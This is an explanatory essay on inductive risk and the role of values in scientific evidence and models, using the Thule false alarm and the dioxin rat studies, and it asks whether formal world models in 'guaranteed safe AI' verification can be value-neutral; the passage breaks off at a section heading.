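# Inductive risk and value judgements in scientific models, and whether formal world models for AI verification can be value-neutral

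## Background: errors, values and models

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on evidence that does not settle it. The term comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel and is central to a long dispute about whether scientists can judge evidence and build models without relying on moral or political values. The dispute now also applies to AI safety, where some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. Any such proof has to start from a model of the world that somebody built.

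### Two ways of being wrong

On October 5, 1960, a newly installed American radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. The warning reached NORAD, the command that watched for such attacks, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). Soviet missiles needed about 30 minutes to arrive, and a president who received a credible warning would have had perhaps 10 of those minutes to decide whether to launch.

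The radar had detected the moon. It was rising over the horizon where an attack would have appeared, it reflected radar waves, and the system's designers had not thought of it. Accounts of the next few minutes differ. In some that Wright collected, the people in charge calmly check the equipment, and in others they come close to panic. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) supports the calmer version, in which they quickly understood that the report was false. The political situation also helped them. International tensions were not especially high that week, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, as Smith points out in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985).

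The people on duty had to accept or reject the claim that an attack was under way. Accepting it would have been a false positive, the error of accepting a false claim. If the missiles had been real, dismissing the signal would have been a false negative, the error of rejecting a true claim. Inductive risk includes the risk of both kinds of error.

An evidence threshold is the degree of support at which someone accepts a claim or acts on it, and moving the threshold trades one error for the other. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas explains this trade-off with laboratory studies of toxic chemicals. Researchers give a chemical to one group of animals and compare them with an untreated group. Some animals in both groups will usually develop cancer anyway, so the researchers must decide how large a difference between the groups counts as an effect of the chemical. The larger the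 difference they require, the fewer false alarms they raise and the more real harms they miss. Changing the threshold cannot lower both error rates at once, but a better test can, for example one with more animals or more accurate data collection. At Thule, a better test would have meant spending more minutes on checking.

A figure of 99.9 percent leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which is frightening, but so is the prospect of ignoring a real attack. People who weigh those two outcomes differently can want different thresholds on the same evidence, so the figure alone does not determine where the threshold belongs. Richard Rudner in 1953, and later Douglas, argued from this that scientists cannot keep value judgements out of their work.

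### Values and the value-free ideal

Some values do not threaten the objectivity of science. Epistemic values, such as accuracy, consistency, explanatory power and simplicity, serve the search for truth. Scientists use them constantly and sometimes have to trade one against another. For example, a researcher fitting a curve to measurements can often choose between a complicated curve that passes close to every point and a simple one that misses a few, and the measurements alone do not determine the choice. Non-epistemic values are ethical, social, political or economic, such as justice, public health or the protection of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* makes the same distinction using the terms "cognitive" and "contextual".

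Some philosophers doubt that this distinction can be maintained. Helen Longino has argued that even a preference for simplicity or consistency can carry political assumptions. Douglas finds much of this persuasive but keeps the distinction as a reminder of which goals a value mainly serves in a given context. This modest use of the distinction is enough to state the position under dispute.

The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values should play no part in the internal reasoning of science, where scientists gather evidence and decide which hypotheses it supports. Douglas, following Longino, lists three points at which defenders of the ideal accept that values belong in science. Values help people choose which problems to study. They limit the methods a scientist may use, so that nobody may experiment on people without their consent, however informative the results would be.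 And they guide what society does with the findings. A toxicologist who holds the value-free ideal can therefore study a chemical out of concern for public health, refuse to test it on unwilling people, and campaign for a ban if it turns out to cause cancer. But the toxicologist may not let any of that concern influence the judgement of whether the chemical causes cancer.

It is also an ideal, and its more careful defenders and critics word it that way. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel's version is that scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic judgements "as much as possible", and only in choices that are genuinely scientific. So a biased study does not refute the ideal, any more than a miscalculation refutes the ideal of accuracy. A proof that nobody could approach it would be more damaging. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the ideal, which concerns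 what scientists should do, from the claim that they can in principle gather evidence and assess theories without non-epistemic judgements. Someone might reject the ideal because they think the claim is false, or might accept the claim and still not want science to work like that.

Cases where people ignored the ideal show its appeal. Soviet authorities sentenced the biologist Nikolai Vavilov to death because his genetics conflicted with official ideology, and he died in prison. Companies that sell tobacco, food or drugs have paid for research that departed from the usual standards to get the answer they wanted. Yet Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* describes rejection of the ideal as the dominant position among philosophers of science today. Those who reject it do not defend what happened to Vavilov, but most hold that some values have a legitimate place in scientific reasoning,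 though they disagree about which values and what place.

### Models, idealizations and parameters

Much of this reasoning uses models. A scientific model represents a selected part of the world, which philosophers call its target system. The target might be a bridge, a gas, a population of foxes and rabbits, or the climate. No model matches its target in every respect. A small wooden model of a car has the real car's shape but not its materials, so engineers can use it in a wind tunnel to study airflow but can't use it to study crashes.

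An idealization is a deliberate simplification or distortion that makes something complicated easier to model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes two kinds. A modeller can leave things out, as when an astronomer predicting a planet's position next year disregards its colour and weather. A modeller can also introduce a false assumption, such as that the ice on a skating rink is frictionless. The two often go together. The astronomer, for instance, is probably also treating the planet as a perfect sphere. Sometimes a modeller can correct the distortion later, for example by adding friction back into the model of the ice. Philosophers disagree about how often this works, and some argue that certain idealizations can't be removed without dismantling the whole model.

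A parameter is a number in a model that its builders must set by measurement, by judgement, or by fitting the model to data. Smith gives the example of a computer that controls traffic lights using a model of traffic, which includes how long a vehicle takes to cross the junction. Smith once saw the cross-light turn green when a tractor was only halfway over. That parameter was badly set, or at least set with cars in mind. The same lights also miss cyclists, because the system detects vehicles by the metal in them and a bicycle does not contain enough. This second problem comes from an idealization that left cyclists out.

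Climate modellers face the same choices on a far larger scale. They have to summarize many physical processes in approximate submodels, most of which depend on uncertain parameters. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (2017) defines tuning as adjusting those parameters to bring the model's overall output into line with climate observations that the modellers have chosen as targets.

### Guaranteed safe AI

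The models in the AI safety proposal, by contrast, serve as the premises of a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) criticises the way developers usually check an AI system, which is to have people try to make it misbehave. This can reveal failures, but a clean result does not show that none remain. The paper calls for developers of high-risk systems to supply a quantitative guarantee instead, and uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that would produce one from three components.

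- The **formal world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, precise enough to prove things about.
- The **safety specification** is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, written in the terms of the world model.
- The **verifier** is the procedure that checks, by proof or by a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

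One of their examples concerns DNA synthesis. Suppose a laboratory makes DNA to order and uses an AI system to decide which orders to fill. Most orders serve medicine or research, but a few could help someone make a pathogen. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, and to accept useful ones. For each order, the system must establish that the risk of harm, as calculated in the world model, is below a cautiously chosen bound. Without a world model, the laboratory could prove facts only about the system's inputs and outputs, such as that it rejects every sequence on a fixed list. To prove anything about whether people fall ill, the laboratory needs a description of how sequences cause illness.

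Choosing the bound is a value judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues treat it as one, and want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. They want the world model, by contrast, to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution by being a sound overapproximation. Such a model allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more.

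In machine learning, "world model" often means a neural network that has learned from data to predict what will happen next. Such a network may predict well even though nobody can inspect the assumptions behind its predictions. A formal world model should instead be something people can read and check, though machine learning may help to write it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. They put a trained black-box simulator at Level 1, one step above having no world model. Level 3 requires a full audit by human experts, and Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.

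### What a proof covers

Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, set out the main limitation of such proofs at a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, decades before anyone proposed them for AI. The US Defense Department had been spending heavily on "program verification", a set of techniques for proving computer programs correct. Smith concluded that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm at Thule.

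In Smith's account, programmers settle on a model of the problem before they write anything. In the terms of that model, they write a specification, which states what the program should achieve, and the program itself, which lays out how to achieve it. A proof of correctness then shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. This is a real result, but it establishes only that two formal descriptions agree, so Smith thought computer scientists should call it "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness" altogether.

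A program can meet its specification and still not do what its designers wanted. Smith imagines a program for factoring numbers, whose specification requires only two numbers that multiply to give the original. Someone enters 14, hoping for 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The program met its specification and the proof was sound, but the programmer had forgotten to rule out the trivial answer. At Thule, the designers' model of what could appear over the horizon did not include the moon. A specification written in the terms of that model could not have mentioned the moon, and a proof would have succeeded without revealing the gap. The 99.9 percent figure has the same weakness, because however the system arrived at it, the system could not have allowed for a possibility that none of its designers had considered.

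A proof relates a system to a model, but not the model to the world. Simulations have the same limit because they are also built from models. Testing the model requires using the system in the real world and watching where it goes wrong. People found out about the moon this way, and Smith hoped nobody would ever have the chance to test a missile defence system like this.

The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted on a blog by egdaylight, adds that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, which would put most of the danger in what a proof does not check. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent must supply a proof before each action it takes. The paper cites Smith and splits the missing link into two conditions. Fidelity requires the system's record of the world to remain valid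 while the system runs. Adequacy requires that whenever a valid record satisfies the rules, the world it describes is safe. Suppose an agent has a spending limit and its records show every payment within budget. If a service has charged extra fees that never reached the records, fidelity has failed, as it did at Thule. If the records are accurate but the rules never mentioned a kind of spending that the client cared about, adequacy has failed, as it did with the factoring program.

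Somebody therefore has to judge whether a formal world model is faithful enough to support a safety proof. They will have incomplete evidence, and they may trust a bad model or reject a good one. This looks much like inductive risk. Yet the three-part design suggests that values can be confined to the safety specification, while the world model represents only facts and uncertainty. This can be called the separation view. If it is right, people who disagree about acceptable risk can debate the specification and leave the world model to experts. Otherwise, some of what they disagree about will already be inside the model, where a public debate over the specification would miss it. The question is whether values enter scientific models at all and, if they do, whether they also enter formal world models.

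## The argument that standards of evidence depend on the costs of error

Evidence almost never proves a scientific claim, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. The best-known argument against the value-free ideal starts here. In the 1940s and 1950s, several philosophers concluded that this decision depends on what would happen if the claim turned out to be wrong. If so, scientists make ethical judgements when they decide whether the evidence is sufficient, which the ideal forbids.

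### Churchman, Rudner and Hempel

Churchman (1948), in *Statistics, Pragmatics, Induction*, started from the traditional division between deduction and induction. A mathematician deduces theorems from axioms by strict rules, but a scientist generalises from particular observations, which do not single out one general statement as correct. Philosophers had looked for further guides, such as simplicity or convenience, while Churchman looked to purposes. In a passage quoted by Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, he treats every scientific hypothesis as a possible course of action towards some end, so how good a hypothesis is depends partly on what somebody means to do with it.

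Five years later Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument the form that philosophers still discuss. He thought the usual reasons for finding values in science were too weak. People had pointed out that scientists choose their problems and that they are human beings with likes and dislikes. A defender of value-free science could answer that choosing a problem comes before the research, and that personal bias is a failing which good scientists try to reduce. Rudner wanted a value judgement that nobody could avoid by being a better scientist. His argument runs like this:

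1. Scientists, as part of their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a scientific hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

A laboratory should have a great deal of confidence before it accepts that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. A factory needs less confidence to accept, from a sample, that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. Rudner chose these examples because they are easy to handle, but he thought the point was general. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable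 chain reaction before they detonated it, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in those terms.

Statisticians had already made a similar point. To test a hypothesis, researchers must choose a significance level, which is the rate of false alarms they will tolerate when there is no real effect. One textbook that Rudner quotes gives 5 percent, 1 percent and 0.3 percent as the usual levels and says there is "nothing sacred" about them. Another, by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, says it is subjective whether a false alarm or a missed effect is more important to avoid.

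Rudner's claim is about what accepting a hypothesis involves, not about how scientists behave, which he thought nobody could settle from an armchair. A scientist who uses the 5 percent level out of habit, without considering the consequences, is therefore not a counterexample, because that scientist still accepts some balance between the two errors. Rudner objected that people who make such decisions unconsciously leave part of their method uncontrolled, and he wanted objectivity to include being precise about these decisions.

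The argument depends largely on the premise that scientists accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, denied this and held that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses. The philosopher Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but he separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct.

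Hempel's 1965 essay "Science and Human Values" distinguishes what values can and cannot do in science. As Douglas recounts, Hempel held that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. But scientists also need rules for when to accept a hypothesis, and any such rule can have four outcomes.

| | The hypothesis is true | The hypothesis is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists accept it** | Correct acceptance | False positive |
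| **Scientists reject it** | False negative | Correct rejection |

Hempel argued that nobody can judge whether a rule for accepting hypotheses is adequate without first deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. When accepting a hypothesis leads to a definite action, this means weighing practical and ethical consequences. He thought the question was much harder in pure research, where no particular action follows, and there he looked to the goals of science itself, such as increasingly reliable and extensive knowledge.

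Douglas argues in her 2016 lectures, *The Rightful Place of Science*, that epistemic values alone cannot set the threshold for when evidence is strong enough to rely on today. Precision and successful prediction help scientists judge how strong the evidence is, and the promise of further discoveries helps them decide which theory to work on next.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, think this argument misdescribes how scientists accept theories. On their account, a significance level only helps researchers decide whether the patients in one group really differed from those in another. To conclude that smoking causes cancer, scientists also have to rule out the alternatives, using a variety of methods. They argue that these internal standards are enough to keep thresholds from being arbitrary, and they expect rational disagreements to fade eventually.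 They are right that one test rarely establishes a theory. But scientists still have to decide when they have ruled out enough alternatives, and a regulator often has to set a limit on a chemical years before the disagreement fades.

### Deriving the threshold

Hempel regarded rules of acceptance as a special case of rules for making decisions, so we can use decision theory to weigh his four outcomes numerically. The method, which Jeffrey calls the Bayes criterion, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

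Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the hypothesis is true. Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing, that wrongly accepting the hypothesis costs *A*, and that wrongly rejecting it costs *R*. Accepting is a mistake only if the hypothesis is false, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*)*A*. Rejecting is a mistake only if the hypothesis is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is *pR*. Accepting is the better choice when

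(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *A* < *p*(*A* + *R*), and therefore

***p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)**

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

| Cost of wrongly accepting : cost of wrongly rejecting | Accept when the probability exceeds | Largest tolerable chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 19 : 1 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
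| 999 : 1 | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row matches the warning from Thule. Taken at face value, a certainty of 99.9 percent only just reaches the threshold for a president who thinks that launching by mistake would be 999 times as bad as ignoring a real attack. If the president thinks it would be 2,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 99.95 percent, and the same warning falls short.

The threshold can also be far below 0.5. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, contrasts emergency rooms with courts. Doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient as a possible case, the doctor should act on any probability above 0.01. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one,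 the court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 0.91. So a doctor who acts on a 2 percent chance of a heart attack and a juror who won't convict on an 80 percent chance of guilt may both be reasoning well.

The derivation does not need the assumption that correct decisions involve no loss. Jeffrey points out that for a choice between two actions, it is enough to compare how much better one would be than the other in each possible case. *A* then stands for how much better it would be to reject the hypothesis than to accept it if it is false, and *R* for how much better it would be to accept it than to reject it if it is true. His example is someone deciding whether to skate on Lake Carnegie, who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, which gives a probability of 0.8 that it will hold. If falling in would be as bad as skating would be good, the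 threshold is 0.5 and the skater should go. If falling in would be 19 times as bad as skating would be good, the threshold is 0.95 and the skater should stay on the shore. Here *R* is a missed pleasure rather than a harm.

The 0.95 in the table refers to the probability that a hypothesis is true given the evidence, whereas the 5 percent significance level is how often a test would raise a false alarm if there were no effect. If researchers test 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 cause cancer, and their test catches 80 of those 100, then at the 5 percent level it also flags 45 of the 900 harmless chemicals. Of the 125 positive results, 45 are wrong, so a positive result makes it only 64 percent probable that a chemical causes cancer. Rudner blurs the distinction between the two when he explains the 5 percent level as being wrong one time in twenty over the long run. The costs of error still bear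 on which level to choose, but setting it from those costs also requires some idea of how common real effects are and how many of them the test catches.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule for cases where nobody can defend any particular starting probability for each hypothesis. For each way of interpreting the test, the researcher calculates the expected loss if one hypothesis is true and the expected loss if the other is, then picks the method whose larger expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey calls this a counsel of extreme pessimism. The rule still requires a value judgement, because the researcher must decide how bad each mistake would be.

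### Errors inside the research: the dioxin case

Hempel discussed only the final step, where scientists accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas argued in her 2000 paper that scientists take the same kind of risk much earlier, whenever they choose a method, classify what they observe, or interpret the results. Her example is research on dioxins, which are widespread toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study in which they gave rats one of three doses of dioxin and compared them with rats that received none. Regulators relied heavily on the study, especially on the liver tumours in the female rats.

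The first choice is the significance level, where the two possible errors harm different groups. A false positive makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, so regulators are likely to impose needless costs on industry. A false negative makes it look safer than it is, and more people become ill as a result. Researchers usually space their doses a factor of ten apart, so if they miss a real effect at one dose, the dose they report as safe will be at least ten times too high. Larger groups of animals would help, but a two-year study with just 200 rats cost roughly $3 million. Douglas admits that scientists usually take their significance level from the tradition of their field or from a software package, but she argues that anyone who chose it deliberately would have to weigh public health against the costs of regulation.

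Classifying the evidence was just as uncertain. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver three times. Kociba's team published the first reading in 1978. Robert Squire made the second in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Seven pathologists, assembled by a contractor at the paper industry's request, made the third in 1990. Each cell below gives the number of rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant, out of the number examined. Doses are in nanograms of dioxin per kilogram of body weight per day.

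| Dose | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Across all the groups, the pathologists counted 66 rats with tumours in 1978, 84 in 1980 and 30 in 1990, although nobody had repeated the experiment. Part of the drop may be due to a new system for classifying abnormalities in rat livers, which toxicologists had introduced in the mid-1980s to make such judgements clearer. But the seven pathologists who used it still disagreed, so they settled the matter by majority vote. The published account described agreement among four of the seven as a consensus.

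Douglas asks what a pathologist should do with a borderline slide. Calling every borderline case harmless produces few false positives but misses real cancers, while calling every one malignant misses few cancers but produces more false positives. Either choice changes how dangerous dioxin appears. Maine used the lower counts from 1990 to relax its water-quality standards.

All three readings found a statistically significant increase in tumours at the two higher doses and no significant increase at the lowest. The pathologists' judgement affected how potent dioxin seemed, but not the conclusion that it promotes tumours in rats. The counts also do not simply follow the funders' interests, since Dow's own scientists found more than twice as many rats with tumours as the paper industry's panel did. The table is good evidence that experts had room for judgement, but it cannot show that values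 influenced their judgements.

Douglas supports blinding pathologists to which group a slide comes from, as a good guard against their seeing what they want to see. Pathologists may still have a general leaning towards or away from calling tumours. If borderline cases are spread evenly across the groups, that leaning should affect dosed and control rats alike and leave the difference between them roughly the same. In the dioxin study, however, borderline cases were most common at the two higher doses. Complete blinding was also impossible, because dioxin at those doses poisons the liver directly, and a pathologist looking for tumours can see the damage under the microscope.

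The numbers partly support Douglas. At the middle dose, the tumour rate exceeded the control group's by about 35 percentage points in the 1980 reading and by about 16 in the 1990 reading. Comparing dosed rats with controls would have cancelled out a bias that affected every group equally, but it did not cancel out this disagreement between pathologists. The disagreement does not prove that either reader was biased, because the classification system changed between the two readings.

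To interpret the results, toxicologists had two models of how cancer risk depends on dose. In the threshold model, a chemical has no effect below a certain dose, so regulators can look for a safe level. In the linear model, the risk is proportional to the dose, so any dose carries some risk and regulators have to decide how much to accept. For chemicals that damage DNA, US agencies used the linear model and limited the lifetime cancer risk to one in a million.

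The threshold model follows the toxicological maxim that the dose makes the poison. The linear model comes from research on radiation, where a single particle can in principle cause the mutation that starts a tumour. Dioxin fits neither model neatly, because it strongly promotes the growth of cells that are already cancerous but does not seem to damage DNA itself.

Kociba's study used too few rats to distinguish between the models. The rats at the lowest dose had no more tumours than the control group, which looks like a threshold. But a straight line drawn back from the middle dose in the 1990 reading would predict an increase of only about 1.6 percentage points at the lowest dose. With 50 rats at each dose, that is less than one extra rat with a tumour, and chance variation would easily hide it. Regulators can't ignore an increase of that size, though, because even one extra cancer per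 hundred people would mean 100,000 cases in a population of ten million.

Supporters of a threshold pointed to the 1990 reading, in which all 18 rats with tumours at the highest dose also showed acute liver damage, as did eight of the nine at the middle dose. Dioxin may have been killing liver cells, and the tumours may have arisen as the liver rapidly grew new cells to replace them. Toxicologists generally think that this kind of poisoning has a threshold, in which case the tumours would have one too. Opponents replied that the damage and the tumours might occur together without one causing the other, and that dioxin also promotes tumours in other organs.

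Countries that assumed a threshold had set acceptable levels of dioxin about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. Douglas concludes that scientists choosing between the models should consider which mistake would be worse. The size of the gap makes the choice important, but it doesn't follow that scientists have to make it on their own. They could describe both models to the regulator, an option that critics of the argument have emphasized.

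Douglas does not extend the argument to all of science. If scientists are virtually certain of something, they have little reason to consider what would happen if they were wrong. Some research, such as work on the coherence of atomic beams, has no foreseeable effect on anyone outside the field. For results whose uses are hard to predict, she would judge case by case whether the argument applies.

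### Direct and indirect roles for values

Letting values into so many stages of research raises the worry that a company will find its own chemical harmless because it wants that result. To guard against this, Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. Values play a direct role when they are themselves reasons for a choice. For example, the rule that experiments on people require their consent does not depend on any risk of error. Values play an indirect role when they help someone decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. Douglas allows both roles where the value-free ideal already admits values, such as in choosing which problems to study. She allows only the indirect role when scientists characterize data, interpret evidence or accept theories.

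Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, illustrates this with a scientist who has to say whether a stretch of coast will collapse within five years. A false alarm would force people out of their homes for nothing, and a missed collapse could injure them. Both harms are good reasons to care how much evidence the scientist has, but they don't make a collapse any more or less likely. Treating them as if they did would be wishful thinking. Lewens quotes Douglas on this point: "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so."

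In the formula, values may affect *A* and *R*, which set the threshold, but only evidence may affect *p*. Some probability short of certainty is then enough to change the scientist's mind, whatever *A* and *R* are. This offers real protection, but a determined person can get round it. Suppose a manufacturer considers a needless ban to be 9,999 times as bad as a missed hazard. The threshold for accepting that its chemical is dangerous becomes 0.9999, which no affordable animal study is likely to reach. The manufacturer has kept its values in the indirect role and still got the answer it wanted. It gives too little weight to other people's health, but the distinction between roles does not help anyone decide which weights are acceptable.

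Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of their errors because people are to blame for harm they cause through recklessness or negligence, and she sees no reason to exempt scientists. An exemption might make sense if the search for truth outweighed everything else, but society does not treat it that way. As evidence, Douglas cites the limits on experiments with human subjects and the United States' decision in the 1990s to abandon the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator.

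Elliott asks why this responsibility should cover only the harm done by mistakes. A scientist who cares about consequences might also count the benefits of being right, and if all harms and benefits count, the distinction between the roles no longer matters. The general form of the threshold formula supports his worry. In that formula, *A* measures how much better it would be to reject a false hypothesis than to accept it. If a company would profit from a correct finding that its chemical is harmless, the profit raises *A* as much as an equal loss from a false alarm would. Decision theory gives no reason to count the loss but not the profit, so anyone who wants to exclude the profit, as Douglas does, needs a separate moral argument about what scientists owe the public.

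Other critics doubt that the distinction is drawn in the right place, or that it exists. Hicks (2014) argues that it does not adequately analyse two real cases. Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, accepts that Douglas's criticisms of the value-free ideal pose a serious challenge, but finds her positive proposal ambiguous. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reject the distinction because, they argue, social values have no legitimate place in setting thresholds. One of their reasons is that people have no shared way to settle disagreements about such values, so bringing them in would make scientific disputes harder to resolve.

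Lewens thinks that Douglas may be too strict. Some hypotheses are partly factual and partly evaluative. Whether a policy improves people's well-being, for instance, depends on what it means for a life to go well. Lewens suggests that careful ethical argument about that question, unlike wishful thinking, could sometimes count directly in favour of such a hypothesis. Douglas could reply that scientists should settle the definition first and test the claim afterwards, which would keep values out of the test. Lewens uses a case from conservation biology to argue that this does not always work, because choosing the right concepts can be part of the science. Even if he is right, the objection does not apply to purely factual claims, such as whether dioxin causes tumours at a given dose.

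Elliott thinks Hempel's logical point holds for claims of that kind. A biological hypothesis is no more likely to be true because it would advance equality. Elliott is much less confident that anyone could use the distinction to police research. Scientists reach many judgements through trained habit and cannot always tell whether a value changed their standard of evidence or changed how the evidence looked to them. Someone accused of wishful thinking can also say, perhaps sincerely, that they were only being careful. The paper industry's pathologists would have published the same count whether they found so few tumours because they hoped for a low number, because they wanted clearer signs before calling something a tumour, or because they were applying the new classification as well as they could.

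## The case for keeping values out: report probabilities, hedge, and let others decide

A pathologist who can't tell whether a slide shows a tumour could record it as "borderline". A colleague could count the rats with tumours twice, once including all the borderline slides and once including none, and give the regulator both totals. Nobody in the laboratory would have weighed public health against the cost of regulation. Defenders of the value-free ideal think scientists can do something like this in most cases. They generally accept that evidence falls short of proof and that mistakes can hurt people, but they want scientists to report the uncertainty so that whoever must act can decide how much of it to tolerate.

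*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) gives political reasons for keeping values out of science. In a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, and a handful of experts should not set them indirectly through their findings. The same concern applies to private choices, since a patient choosing a treatment loses some autonomy if the medical facts they are given already reflect someone else's moral views.

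Betz also separates two versions of the inductive risk argument. On the first, scientists *cannot* avoid value judgements when they produce results that matter for policy. On the second, which he finds in Douglas and considers stronger, they *should not* avoid them, because anyone making a choice with serious consequences ought to think about those consequences. A scientist who settled every uncertain choice by rolling a die would be a problem for the first version, since it is hard to say which moral view those choices would express. The example doesn't weaken the second version, because it is irresponsible to decide by die roll when public health is at stake.

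### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey makes the simplest proposal, which is that scientists should report only how probable a hypothesis is. In his example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine, finds no active virus, and arrives at some probability that the whole batch is free of it. Whether that probability is high enough depends on what the vaccine is for, which the hypothesis doesn't specify. A physician may want to inoculate children, while a vet may want to inoculate pet monkeys.

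Suppose the hypothesis has a probability of 0.99, the physician needs at least 0.999, and the vet needs only 0.95. If the laboratory accepts the hypothesis, that is the right answer for the vet but a dangerous one for the physician. If the laboratory rejects it, the vet throws away a batch worth using. Adopting the strictest standard anyone might need would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. Reporting 0.99 lets both decide correctly. The problem is worse for a supposed law of nature, which may bear on many decisions where errors have very different consequences.

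Jeffrey used this to turn Rudner's argument around. If accepting a hypothesis depends on values, he argued, and no single set of values suits every use, then accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job. He admitted that this view had great difficulties. Nobody had a satisfactory theory of how probable a body of evidence makes a hypothesis, and using one would be hard in practice. His view also looks unlike ordinary science, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

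Jeffrey also rejects Rudner's reply that reporting a probability means accepting a hypothesis about it, and he seems to be right about what goes on in a scientist's head. The skater at Lake Carnegie can be 80 percent sure the ice will hold without accepting any further claim about that number. Douglas argues instead that if the scientist does not accept the figure of 0.99, we can ask how probable it is that 0.99 is correct, then how probable *that* answer is, and so on forever.

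Uygun Tunç and Tunç, following the philosopher Henschen (2021), reply that in a real experiment these questions end after a few steps. In a rat study, researchers can ask how probable it is that the chemical has no effect, then whether the statistical assumptions behind that answer hold, and then whether the pathologists misread slides or the groups of rats differed from the start. They can check each of these. Assigning rats to groups at random makes large differences between the groups unlikely, and counting the borderline slides both ways shows how much the pathologists' judgement could affect the result.

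That answers the infinite regress argument, but it is less effective against Douglas's more modest point that anyone who stops checking has judged the remaining uncertainty too small to worry about. Three rounds of checks might be enough for a vaccine meant for monkeys but not for one meant for children.

Having a degree of belief is also different from reporting it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that Rudner's critics were partly right, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that these advisers must convert their beliefs to some public scale and choose how to do so.

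The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has such scales. O'Reilly, in *Uncertainty*, describes its wording as highly specialised, with separate scales for different kinds of judgement. On its likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" means at least 90 percent. If a scientist's degree of belief is slightly above or below 90 percent, "very likely" may overstate it. "Likely" is safe, because the category extends to 100 percent, but readers may then think the finding is much weaker than the scientist does.

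A defender of the value-free ideal can suggest a finer scale, a report of "85 to 95 percent", or a rule that everybody rounds down. Any of these would spare the individual scientist a moral judgement in each case. But whoever adopts the rounding rule has decided for every scientist that understating a finding is better than overstating it. Steele has shown that advisers must make a choice that isn't determined by their beliefs, but it is less clear that this choice must depend on the stakes each time.

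Jeffrey's proposal therefore defeats Rudner's original argument, which depends on the premise that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses outright, but not the version about advisers, who have to make public statements that other people will rely on.

### Deciding what to believe and deciding what to do

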